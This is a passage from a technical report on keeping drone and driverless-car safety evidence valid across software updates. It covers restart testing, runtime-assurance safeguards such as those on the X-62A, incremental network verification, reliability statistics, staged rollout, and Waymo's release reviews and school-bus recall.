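**Interrupted updates.** Testers should cut the power while the drone is installing new software and check that it then starts with a complete old version or a complete new one. It's better to cut the power after each step of the installation than at random times. If the installation takes 200 seconds and is vulnerable for only half a second, 100 random power cuts have a 22 percent chance of hitting that half-second at least once.

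**Mixed versions.** If an update replaces five modules and stops partway, the drone could end up with any of 30 mixtures of old and new (2^5 − 2). Testers should check that it won't take off with any mixture the agency hasn't approved, and that the new version can read information the old one saved. Suppose the old software numbers its operating states from 1 to 4 (searching, tracking, returning and landed), and the update inserts "reacquiring" as number 3. A drone that saved a 3 for "returning" would then restart in "reacquiring" and search for a lost truck instead of returning.

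Testers can replace a drone's camera or lidar while the power is off and check that the drone refuses to use the old part's calibration values. They should also restart the drone in simulated flight and check that it reloads its saved sensor calibration. If it recalibrated instead, a routine that assumes the drone is standing still would treat its motion as sensor error.

**A restart in each operating state.** The builder first has to decide what the drone should do:

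| Operating state | Behaviour after the planner's computer restarts |
|---|---|
| Searching | Hover, reload the settings and search record, then continue |
| Tracking | Hover until the detector has checked for people, then search for the vehicle |
| Reacquiring | Discard the old prediction and return to searching |
| Returning | Keep the original return point and fly home without detours |
| Landed | Keep the motors off until an operator has checked the drone |

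Testers then restart the planner's computer, the autopilot, the camera and the radio separately in each of the five states, which makes 20 combinations. Some faults depend on the exact moment of the restart, so a single successful restart is weak evidence. If 59 restarts in a row succeed, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent would fail. Doing this for all 20 combinations takes 1,180 restarts, or about 39 hours at two minutes each. Testers should then fly the drone a few times over an empty area, since the simulator may not reproduce how it moves while a part is down.

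**Long continuous running.** The agency's flights last five hours, but crews may leave the drones switched on between flights. The builder should find the longest running time in the logs and run a drone on the bench for at least twice as long. During the run, testers should plot free memory, response time and clock error, and calculate when each would reach its limit.

Some clock faults take too long to appear for testers to wait for them. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds, for example, returns to zero after 49.7 days, so testers should set it to a few minutes before that point and let it run. To find memory leaks, testers need a long run or a heavier workload.

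The builder should repeat the short tests after every update, even if its description doesn't mention start-up, because Tesla's update introduced a fault that appeared only when a car woke up.

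## Safeguards that stay in place while the learned part changes

The model helicopter in Jagtap and colleagues' restart experiment had a simple controller that took over when the complex one sent dangerous commands. This kind of design, which engineers call runtime assurance, is also useful for upgrades. If a safeguard keeps the vehicle safe whatever commands the complex controller sends, the builder could in principle retrain that controller every week without repeating the safety tests.

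### From Simplex to military guidance

Suppose the builder gives the patrol drone a learned planner. The planner proposes a command, such as flying north at 20 metres per second. A monitor measures how far the drone is from the edge of its permitted area, and a switching rule checks whether the drone could still stop before reaching it. If so, the command goes to the autopilot; otherwise, a trusted backup brakes the drone and holds it in a hover. The planner regains control once the drone is well clear of the edge. If it regained control too early and kept heading for the edge, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

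The planner can be as complicated as the builder likes, because only the monitor, the rule and the backup have to be trustworthy. Those three can be programs short enough for engineers to verify.

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). Its original purpose was to make upgrades safer. Factories and armed forces were keeping outdated computers and software because a failed upgrade could be so expensive. The best-known account of Simplex is a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, by Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop it.

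Sha gives the example of sorting a list. A fast but unproven program sorts it first, then a slow program that engineers have proved correct fixes any mistakes. Anybody can replace the fast program, even with a person sorting by hand, and the final list will still be in order. This works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of drones with complex software in this way. A 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft. The Department of Defense's 2025 autonomy guidebook recommends runtime assurance, which it describes as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test. The same wrapper can work with any algorithm that fits its interface, and testers can try riskier behaviour because the wrapper will intervene. But the wrapper takes up computing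 time and needs verification of its own. The guidebook also calls it a significant challenge to find the boundary of safe behaviour and check it in real time.

### When the backup should take over

For a single limit, such as the edge of the patrol area, the boundary is a short calculation. The backup should take over when

distance left ≤ v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

where v is the drone's speed towards the edge, t is the reaction time and a is the braking. The first term is how far the drone travels before it starts to brake, and the second is how far it travels while braking. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the result is 60 metres (10 + 50).

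Suppose the agency then fits a heavier camera, and braking falls to 3 metres per second squared. The drone now needs about 77 metres to stop (10 + 67). If nobody updates the rule, the backup still takes over at 60 metres, and the drone crosses the edge at 10 metres per second (√(20² − 2 × 3 × 50)), even though the safeguard's code is unchanged and has no bug.

The monitor measures speed during the flight, so the rule adapts if a new planner flies faster. At 25 metres per second, the original drone's backup would take over at 91 metres. But the rule uses stored values for reaction time and braking, measured before an earlier release. A slower computer that raises the reaction time to 0.8 seconds adds 6 metres to the takeover distance at 20 metres per second, and a new sensor that can overestimate the distance by 2 metres adds another 2. The builder therefore has to revalidate the safeguard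 after any change to the drone's weight, motors, computer or sensors, even if retraining the planner doesn't affect it.

The stored braking value should be close to the worst the drone will achieve, for example with a full payload, a tailwind and a weak battery. If braking averages 3 but sometimes drops to 2.7, a rule based on the average will make the drone brake too late in roughly half of all stops. With a value of 2.7, the drone has to start braking 84 metres from the edge. The drawback is that in an area one kilometre wide, a drone flying towards an edge at full speed could not use the last 84 metres on either side. It would have to slow down to get closer.

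### Learned agents in a modified F-16

The best-documented example of changing learned software quickly behind a fixed safeguard is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it prepared the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

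The school used the first flights after the retrofit to test whether the safeguard still worked, before an agent flew the aircraft. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI*, the new computers that host the learned agents are independent of the F-16's own flight controls. If an agent breaks one of the set limits, the aircraft automatically reverts to those controls.

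Two programmes then shared it. Air Combat Evolution, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, trained agents for dogfights, and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme trained agents for combat beyond visual range. The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, all against simulated opponents. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' agents in minutes.

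Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the DARPA team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. By September 2023 its agents were dogfighting crewed F-16s. They started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

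Engineers changed the software at the aircraft, which could act as its own ground simulator, and the laboratory's team could fly an updated agent within hours. That was too little time to fully re-test an agent between flights. An official from the team said the safety trips made this pace possible without airworthiness problems. The Air Force's releases don't describe what review each change went through. Simulation alone would not have been enough. DARPA's programme manager told Breaking Defense that the early flights had already shown some differences from the simulated results.

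The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights. This is limited evidence about the agents, because Kohler's report doesn't include how often the automatic trips ended a run. The agents also kept changing, so the 21 flights can't establish the reliability of any one version. The flights are better evidence for the safeguard, which stayed the same across many versions of the agents.

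The safeguard included a safety pilot, though, and in late 2022 only three people were qualified for that back-seat role. A patrol drone has no one on board, so its backup has to do on its own everything the safety pilot did after the safeguard tripped.

D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that in April 2026 learned agents used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. A year earlier, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had listed real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the things the aircraft lacked. A parallel set of flights tested another company's agent and, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set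 by their users.

### Blending commands instead of switching

A safety trip protects the aircraft but ends the test run. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a less abrupt safeguard, called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A. Its software keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, which in these tests was a level 180-degree turn. It then finds h, the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path, and mixes the two commands:

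command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh), or 1 if h is negative

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to intervene. If h is in metres and β is 0.05, the backup has 5 percent of the control at a margin of 60 metres, 37 percent at 20 metres and all of it at zero.

Over five flights in September 2024, a test pilot tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area. The software was also supposed to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went over the limit by fractions of a g. The software had limited the commanded load correctly, but its model of how the aircraft responds to commands was too simple. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

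Singletary and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on this model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. A retrofit that changes how the aircraft responds could therefore turn a small overshoot into a large one. Guardrails supervised a human in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related safeguard around a learned controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

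### Can the learned part change freely?

Change impact analysis makes the argument for fixed safeguards precise. If the evidence that a drone stays above 60 metres relies only on the altimeter, the safeguard and the autopilot, retraining the planner doesn't require re-checking that claim. The argument is sound for limits like this one, provided the learned part can't affect the safeguard.

Changing the learned part can undermine a safeguard in ways that are easy to miss. A larger planner can slow down a monitor that shares its computer, just as the retrained detector slowed down the planner. The proof for the backup turn in Guardrails assumes that the aircraft starts upright, banked at less than 90 degrees. An agent retrained to dogfight might learn to roll upside down, and the proof doesn't cover a turn that starts from there.

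A new planner may also rely on the backup more often. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 takeovers. With a planner that triggers it once per 100 flight hours, the backup would fail once every 100,000 fleet flight hours, or about every 200 days. With a retrained planner that triggers it once an hour, it would fail every two days, although it is as reliable as before. The builder should therefore measure how often the backup takes over after every update. A high rate also suggests that the drone spends its time hovering instead of patrolling.

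Safeguards usually also depend on restrictions outside the software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The plan relied on runtime assurance to prevent collisions between the two aircraft and on a fixed minimum altitude to keep them clear of the ground. It also required clear weather, rehearsal in simulation and a safety pilot ready to take control. A later user who drops one of these restrictions is relying on the safeguard for something it wasn't designed to do.

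Most importantly, a safeguard can only enforce a limit that engineers can state exactly and the vehicle can sense without relying on the part that changes:

| Requirement for the drone | Can a fixed safeguard enforce it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above 60 metres | Yes | Altimeter, ability to stop descending |
| Stay inside the patrol area | Yes | Satellite navigation, braking |
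| Keep clear of obstacles | Mostly | Lidar, braking |
| Stay 50 metres from people | Only from people it detects | The learned detector |
| Find 95 percent of vehicles | No | |
| Identify a target correctly | No | |

The rule about people takes its input from the detector, so part of this safeguard changes every time the builder retrains the detector. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a learned component should report "unknown" when its uncertainty is too high or its assumptions no longer hold. The drone could then climb or slow down in fog. That doesn't help when the detector misses someone and doesn't report "unknown". The builder could instead use lidar to keep the drone 50 metres from every object, but the drone would then also have to avoid bushes and fence posts.

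Identification is even harder to safeguard. If an army arms the drone, a fixed safeguard could block an attack outside an approved area, near a listed hospital or without an operator's permission, but it could not check whether the truck in the image is a military one. There is no simple test for that, as there is for whether a list is sorted, and a program that could reliably tell would itself be a better detector. A second learned detector can catch some mistakes, but it may make the same ones and also needs re-testing. Not firing is a good backup, but the drone has no trusted way to tell when to use it.

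The X-62A's safety trips also can't establish that a learned agent is intercepting the right aircraft, although they can stop it from overstressing its own.

### Reusing a proof after retraining

Where a safeguard can't help, engineers can sometimes prove properties of the learned part itself. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a range, for example that no brightness change of up to 2 percent alters the detector's output on a given image. Testing can check only a sample of those inputs. But the proof applies to one set of weights, so it doesn't carry over to a retrained network.

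Many networks consist largely of units that output max(0, x), which is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier calculates an upper limit on the network's output. If that limit is too loose to prove the statement, it splits the problem into cases in which a particular unit is on or off, and tries again. In a very small network, the output might be:

max(0, x) + max(0, −x), for x between −1 and 1

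Engineers can prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is positive the second term is zero, and when x is negative the first term is zero, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. Without the split, adding the maximum of each term gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the statement.

Now suppose retraining changes the network to:

1.1 × max(0, x) + 0.9 × max(0, −x)

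A verifier that starts from scratch would again get a limit of 2 and have to search for a useful split. An incremental verifier starts with the old split and gets limits of 1.1 and 0.9, which are both low enough. It skips the search but still recalculates the limit in each case, so it doesn't assume that the old result holds. If retraining had raised the first weight to 1.6, the recalculation would have shown that the output could be too high, since x = 1 gives an output of 1.6.

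*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced a verifier called IVAN that does this for proofs with many more cases. It keeps a compact record of the old splits and uses it to guide the new ones. IVAN was up to 43 times as fast as starting from scratch, but the geometric mean speed-up was only 2.4 times.

That helps a builder that retrains every month, but only if the first proof was feasible. Researchers often compare verifiers on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, while an image detector typically has millions of weights. Zheng and colleagues still describe severe problems in scaling formal verification to large models. For now, the method is better suited to small learned parts, such as a network that chooses which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. If engineers can renew its proof after each retraining, such a network could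 serve as part of the trusted backup.

The saving also depends on how much the network has changed. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that after a large modification, many old results no longer apply and the verifier may have to search more. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) says that incremental methods work between networks with the same architecture and similar weights. Light retraining might meet those conditions, but a new detector design would not. A more recent incremental method estimates how much further each old case needs to be split.

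*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) deals with cases where the network stays fixed but the statement to be proved changes. Its verifier records combinations of on and off units that it has ruled out, and reuses them where that is logically valid. This would help engineers who can't prove a statement for brightness changes of up to 3 percent and try again with 2 percent, because a combination that is impossible in the wider range is also impossible in the narrower one. It doesn't help after retraining. The same paper mentions an earlier method, FANC, that transfers results between approximate versions of a network, which is closer to what a builder needs when compressing a model for a new computer.

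Even a complete proof of this kind doesn't solve the identification problem. If the detector labels a school bus as a military truck, a verifier may prove that it will keep doing so at every brightness in the range. Engineers can find that error only by comparing the detector's labels with what was there, on test images and in the field.

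## Rebuilding operating evidence through staged release

Ordinary operation can reveal faults that engineers never thought to test for. But operating hours accumulate slowly, and after every release engineers have to decide how many of the earlier hours still count as evidence.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose one version of the drone's software causes crashes at a constant average rate of r per flight hour. If the crashes are independent of each other, the chance of flying T hours without one is:

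P(no crash) = e^(−rT)

To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r, the agency needs so many crash-free hours that a fleet with rate r would have had only a 5 percent chance of achieving them:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

Showing that the crash rate is no higher than one in 100,000 hours requires 300,000 flight hours without a crash. The patrol fleet flies 500 hours a day, so this would take 600 days. A single crash during that time raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 949 days.

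If the builder releases a new version every 30 days, each version flies only 15,000 hours before the next one replaces it. Even if a version never crashes, the agency can conclude only that its crash rate is below about one in 5,000 hours (3 ÷ 15,000). At that rate, the fleet would lose a drone every ten days. After 20 months without a crash, the agency would have its 300,000 hours, but it could not show that any single version crashes less than once every 5,000 hours.

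### What a new version can inherit

One option after an update is to discard the old operating record and start again from zero. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this may be too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but this is rare, so the hours from earlier versions are still relevant, though less so. Adding up the hours of all versions would be worse, because a disastrous update would be credited with its predecessors' good record.

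Change impact analysis is enough when an update does not affect a claim. If an update changes only the detector, for example, all earlier operating hours still count as evidence for the claim about minimum altitude. For claims the update does affect, engineers need a way to give the earlier hours partial weight.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious way to assess a replacement system. Their method is Bayesian, so it starts with beliefs about how often a system fails and updates them with test results. Normally this requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. Littlewood and colleagues instead consider every set of beliefs that fits a few modest statements about the failure rate, and report the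 worst result.

The method treats operation as a series of demands, or occasions on which the system has to work. Each system has a fixed but unknown probability of failing on a demand, the demands are independent, and the conditions of use stay the same. In the simplest useful version, the engineers make two statements:

P(old system's failure probability ≤ p) = 1 − α

P(new system's failure probability ≤ old system's) = c

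If one demand is a five-hour flight, the patrol drone fleet completes 100 demands a day. With p = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, as in one of the researchers' numerical cases, the agency would be 99 percent sure that the old version fails on at most one flight in 1,000, and 90 percent sure that the new version is no worse.

Both statements are then true together with a probability of at least 89 percent (0.90 − 0.01). In the worst case, the new version only just meets the bound if both are true, and otherwise fails on every flight:

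0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

Successful flights quickly rule out the most extreme possibilities:

| Failure-free flights with the new version | Time needed by the whole fleet | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.111 |
| 10 | Less than a day | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 0.00100 |

After ten days, the estimate for the new version is almost as low as the bound for the old one. Reaching the same figure with the zero-failure rule would take about 3,000 flights, or 30 days. This comparison is rough because the rule gives a 95 percent bound instead of an expected value.

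However, the estimate never falls below 0.001, no matter how many flights succeed. The agency has said only that the old version is at least that good and the new one is probably no worse, so the worst case always allows both to be exactly that good. Engineers can remove this floor if they can justify some probability that the old system will never fail. With that probability at 50 percent, 10,000 failure-free demands reduce the estimate to 0.000037. Such a probability might be reasonable for a short program such as the altitude safeguard, but engineers could not justify it for a detector that misses 5 percent of vehicles.

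Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using beliefs about the old version as the starting point for the new one is optimistic, even when an engineer is certain that the new version is better. Testing exposes terrible software quickly but mediocre software slowly, so if the changes turned a terrible version into a mediocre one, a clean test record is less reassuring. In one of their examples, the worst-case estimate after 100,000 failure-free demands is 26 failures per million, but reusing the old beliefs would give about nine.

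### Extensions and objections

Salako and colleagues extended the method from expected values to confidence bounds. In their example, a company wants to be 95 percent confident that its driverless cars have a fatal accident less than once per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. It is already 90 percent confident that they meet a goal 100 times stricter. Without a record from elsewhere, the company needs 75.5 million miles with no fatal accident, compared with 300 million under the zero-failure rule. The difference comes entirely from its initial confidence. A good record from another city or an earlier version of the software can reduce the number further, in some cases to zero.

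If the old version has a short record, the method requires more new miles than if the company had ignored the old version altogether. Confidence in the new version peaks when the old one has about half a billion miles. Beyond that point, more good evidence about the old version lowers confidence in the new one, because the worst case is then that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is just bad enough to miss the target. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject such a belief, and suggest that an absurd worst case may mean the engineers have left out something they know. The method is probably more useful for checking an optimistic claim than for saving test miles.

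It also depends heavily on c, the confidence that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had estimated c numerically. For bug fixes, they suggest looking at how often earlier fixes helped. The drone builder could do the same with its past releases, but only if it had enough flight hours to tell which of them were worse. A retrained detector can also be better on average but much worse at dusk, so c would be different for an agency that flies mostly at dusk.

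Later work removes some of the assumptions. Drones that fly through the same fog are likely to fail together, so their flights are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend this kind of cautious assessment to such cases. Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure, which is closer to what an agency wants to know before the next month of flying. Salako and colleagues' 2021 method still applies only when neither version has failed.

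### Replay and shadow mode

The agency can't wait for operating evidence before it flies a new version, because only flights produce that evidence. It can, however, limit the risk while the hours accumulate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns by trial and error, gives a typical sequence:

offline tests → simulator stress tests → replay → shadow mode → small first group → full release

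Replay is limited because recorded traffic can't react. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned recorded drives into 3D scenes in which a simulated car could leave the recorded route. Collisions were more frequent when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements than when they could brake for the car. But replay undercounted the collisions that the driving software caused, so engineers can't correct the results just by discounting some crashes.

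Replay is better at ranking systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared replay-based scores for eight driving systems with their scores in interactive simulation. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. One very cautious system came third in replay but fifth in the interactive test, which penalised slow driving. Two successive versions of the same software are usually much more alike than these eight systems, so replay may not rank them as reliably. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using at least one test of each kind.

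In shadow mode, the new software receives live sensor data but can't control the vehicle. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, describe how engineers compare what the software would have done with what the driver did, without adding risk on the road. Shadow mode can also expose problems that depend on live timing. In an experiment with upgrades for robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that isolated tests caught 60 percent of the detected regressions and shadow mode caught the other 40 percent. One kind of regression, unstable repeated attempts at a task, appeared only in shadow mode.

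Running two versions at once takes computing power. The patrol drone's old detector and planner use 0.9 seconds of processing time per second, and the new detector needs 0.8 seconds per frame. With only a tenth of each second left, the new detector could process just one frame in eight. A second computer would solve this but add weight and heat.

Shadow mode can't show how the world would have reacted to the new software. Suppose a drone using the old planner follows a truck from 200 metres away, and the new planner would have taken it to within 100 metres. The driver might then have heard the drone and pulled in under some trees. But the drone keeps its distance and the driver carries on, so the log contains both planned routes but no evidence of how the driver would have reacted to the closer approach.

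Small errors also don't build up while the old planner is in control. If the new planner would drift 0.2 metres off course every second, the old planner keeps the drone in the right place and the log records a disagreement of 0.2 metres each time. With the new planner in control, the drone would be 12 metres off course after a minute.

The comparison can also err in the opposite direction, by wrongly counting a plan as dangerous. Weber and colleagues describe a case in which the software's planned path crosses the recorded path of another car, which can't give way because it is only a recording. They propose switching from the recording to simulated road users once the software's route differs too much from the original driver's. The result then depends on how realistically the simulated people behave, which is probably harder to get right for smugglers than for commuters.

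### What a small first group can reveal

Eventually some drones have to fly with the new version in control. Engineers often call this first group a canary release. If the agency updates five drones for a week, they fly 175 hours (5 × 5 × 7). Their chance of revealing a fault that strikes once in 1,000 hours is:

1 − e^(−175/1,000) ≈ 16 percent

A clean week is therefore weak evidence, since such a fault would stay hidden 84 percent of the time. The chance improves as the agency widens the release:

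| Stage | Total hours with the new version | Fault once in 100 hours | Fault once in 1,000 hours | Fault once in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: 5 drones | 175 | 83% | 16% | 2% |
| Week 2: 25 drones | 1,050 | Over 99% | 65% | 10% |
| Week 3: 100 drones | 4,550 | Over 99% | 99% | 37% |

The percentages are the chance that the fault has appeared at least once by the end of each stage.

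An increase in an existing problem is also hard to detect. Suppose the old version makes an emergency landing once per 100 hours, so the agency expects 1.75 in the first week. If the agency stops the release at five or more, it has about a 3 percent chance of stopping a version that is no worse than the old one. But if the new version doubles the rate, the agency has only a 27 percent chance of stopping it that week.

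For faults that strike drones at random, a small group reduces the harm done before the agency reacts, but it still takes one failure to reveal the fault, however many drones are flying. If the agency needs three days to recognise a fault that strikes once in 1,000 hours, the full fleet flies another 1,500 hours in that time and has 1.5 more failures on average. Five drones fly another 75 hours and have an average of 0.075 more failures.

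The agency should choose the five drones at random from different bases and hardware types, and compare them with drones that fly the old version in the same week. If it sends them to a quiet sector in daylight, a low failure count may only reflect the easy conditions.

### Faults that hit every vehicle at once

Some faults affect every drone running the same software at once. The trigger might be a date that the software mishandles, a wrong map or the first snow. Releasing the software to a small group first limits the damage to five drones instead of 100, but only if the trigger occurs while the group is still small.

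Flight hours greatly overstate the evidence against fleet-wide faults, because 100 drones flying on the same clear day are exposed to only one day's weather. The zero-failure rule should therefore count days rather than flight hours. Thirty days without a fleet-wide failure support an upper bound of only one such failure per ten days, whatever the fleet's size.

Quartz (2026) reported in July that several driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a US company, had driven onto flooded roads. Cars that share software are likely to make the same mistake in the same storm, and a trial during a dry week would not reveal it.

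Engineers can create some of the conditions that trigger faults, for example by setting a drone's clock forward or loading a faulty map. For conditions they can't create, such as snow, the agency could keep half the fleet on the old version until the new one has flown in them. This helps only if the old version doesn't have the same fault.

### Mixed versions and rollback

A fleet that runs two versions gathers evidence about each more slowly. If 25 of the 100 drones fly the new version for 30 days, they accumulate only 3,750 hours, enough to bound its crash rate at one per 1,250 hours.

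Different software versions can also interact badly. Suppose drones on the old version give way to any drone with a lower serial number, and drones on the new version give way to any drone with less battery charge. Either rule works if both drones follow it, but in a mixed pair both may hold their course. With five updated drones in a fleet of 100, 475 of the 4,950 pairs are mixed and only ten consist of two updated drones. A fault in how updated drones deal with each other would therefore rarely appear in the first group, unless the agency bases the five together.

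Hardware differences add further combinations. Quartz (2026) reported in May that about 100 of Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles were a new model, the Ojai. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that builds separate update and rollback packages for vehicles with different controllers. The vehicles installed the correct packages, but this was shown only on a small laboratory testbed.

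According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), vehicles can automatically roll back to an earlier software version when an over-the-air update fails to install. It is harder to decide when to withdraw an update that installs correctly but makes an aircraft fly badly. The agency should set the limits that trigger a rollback before the release, for example one crash or five emergency landings in the first group of aircraft to receive the update, because people who have worked on it for months will be tempted to explain problems away.

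The earlier version's operating evidence applies again after a rollback only if the drone returns to its whole earlier configuration. The old detector needs its old monitor threshold, and it may not work properly with a camera installed since. The surroundings may have changed too. If the agency rolls back the snow update in January, it also has to restore the ban on flying over snow. If the update closed a security hole, rolling back reopens it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that engineers test rollback and monitoring before full release, and the agency can practise both on the first group.

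### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's unusually detailed account of its own process, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), lists twelve criteria for reviewing each candidate release. They include predicted collision rates compared with those of human drivers, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and cybersecurity. Waymo uses test data from the candidate together with operating data from earlier approved versions that are still "behaviorally relevant". Old evidence therefore counts in part, but the paper gives no formula for how much.

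Each method of evaluation has an owner who reports on the candidate. A committee of senior leaders then drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether and how to release the software. The board can exclude a condition such as denser fog, introduce the release in phases across the fleet and in each city, cap the total mileage and divide the permitted miles among cities. A cap limits the expected harm even when the evidence is weak. If the border agency knew only that a version crashed less than once in 5,000 hours, a cap of 1,000 hours would keep the expected number of crashes below 0.2.

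During the early phases of a release, Waymo uses additional monitoring to check whether the cars perform as predicted, and it can suspend part or all of its service. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a release or led to restrictions. The company may add reviews for a new set of sensors or a new vehicle model. In July 2026, Quartz reported that Waymo had begun driving Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a specialist on board, as it does before a new model operates with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo (2025) says that for a new city, it compares the software's driving with a proven baseline and delivers any refinements through its regular releases.

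This is Waymo's own description, and Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave out the numerical targets. They don't give the size of the first group or the length of each phase either, so outsiders can't calculate how likely the rollout is to reveal a fault of a given frequency.

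## Driverless-car updates that created or failed to fix faults

Waymo keeps the numerical targets for its releases private, but once it decides that a safety defect has gotten past its reviews, US law requires it, like any manufacturer, to file a recall report with NHTSA, the road safety regulator. A recall doesn't necessarily mean bringing cars in for repair. Waymo owns its whole fleet and fixes most faults by sending out new software, sometimes before it files the report.

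### What a recall filing contains

Recall filings are the best public record of faults tied to particular software versions. In them, a manufacturer has to describe the defect, the affected vehicles or software, the events that led to the recall, and the repair. News stories rarely include the software version, and companies have little reason to describe dangerous faults in their release notes.

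The filings, which the company writes itself, still leave out a lot. In the three Waymo filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, the field for the cause is blank, so readers have to infer it from the description of the defect. None of the three includes the distance the cars drove with the affected software or the tests the software passed before release. All three give the "estimated percentage with defect" as 100, which means that every listed vehicle had the faulty software, although only a few may have shown the fault.

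A manufacturer can also report a defect long after repairing it, because the five-working-day deadline runs only from when the manufacturer decides that a defect exists. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted in May 2025, covers software that a release of 7 November 2024 had already replaced.

### The school-bus fault of August 2025

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this behaviour to software versions starting with the 20 August 2025 release.

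Waymo's software already had a feature that keeps a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved on.

A change elsewhere in the software therefore caused a fault in a feature that had worked acceptably before. To catch it with change impact analysis, engineers would have had to trace the new predictions to every rule that uses them, and then to the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus. Waymo doesn't describe its analysis in the filing, so it may have missed this link or tested the behaviour without seeing a failure.

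| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the first affected release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on; Waymo finds the event through its own monitoring |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and identify the behaviour |
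| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the report |

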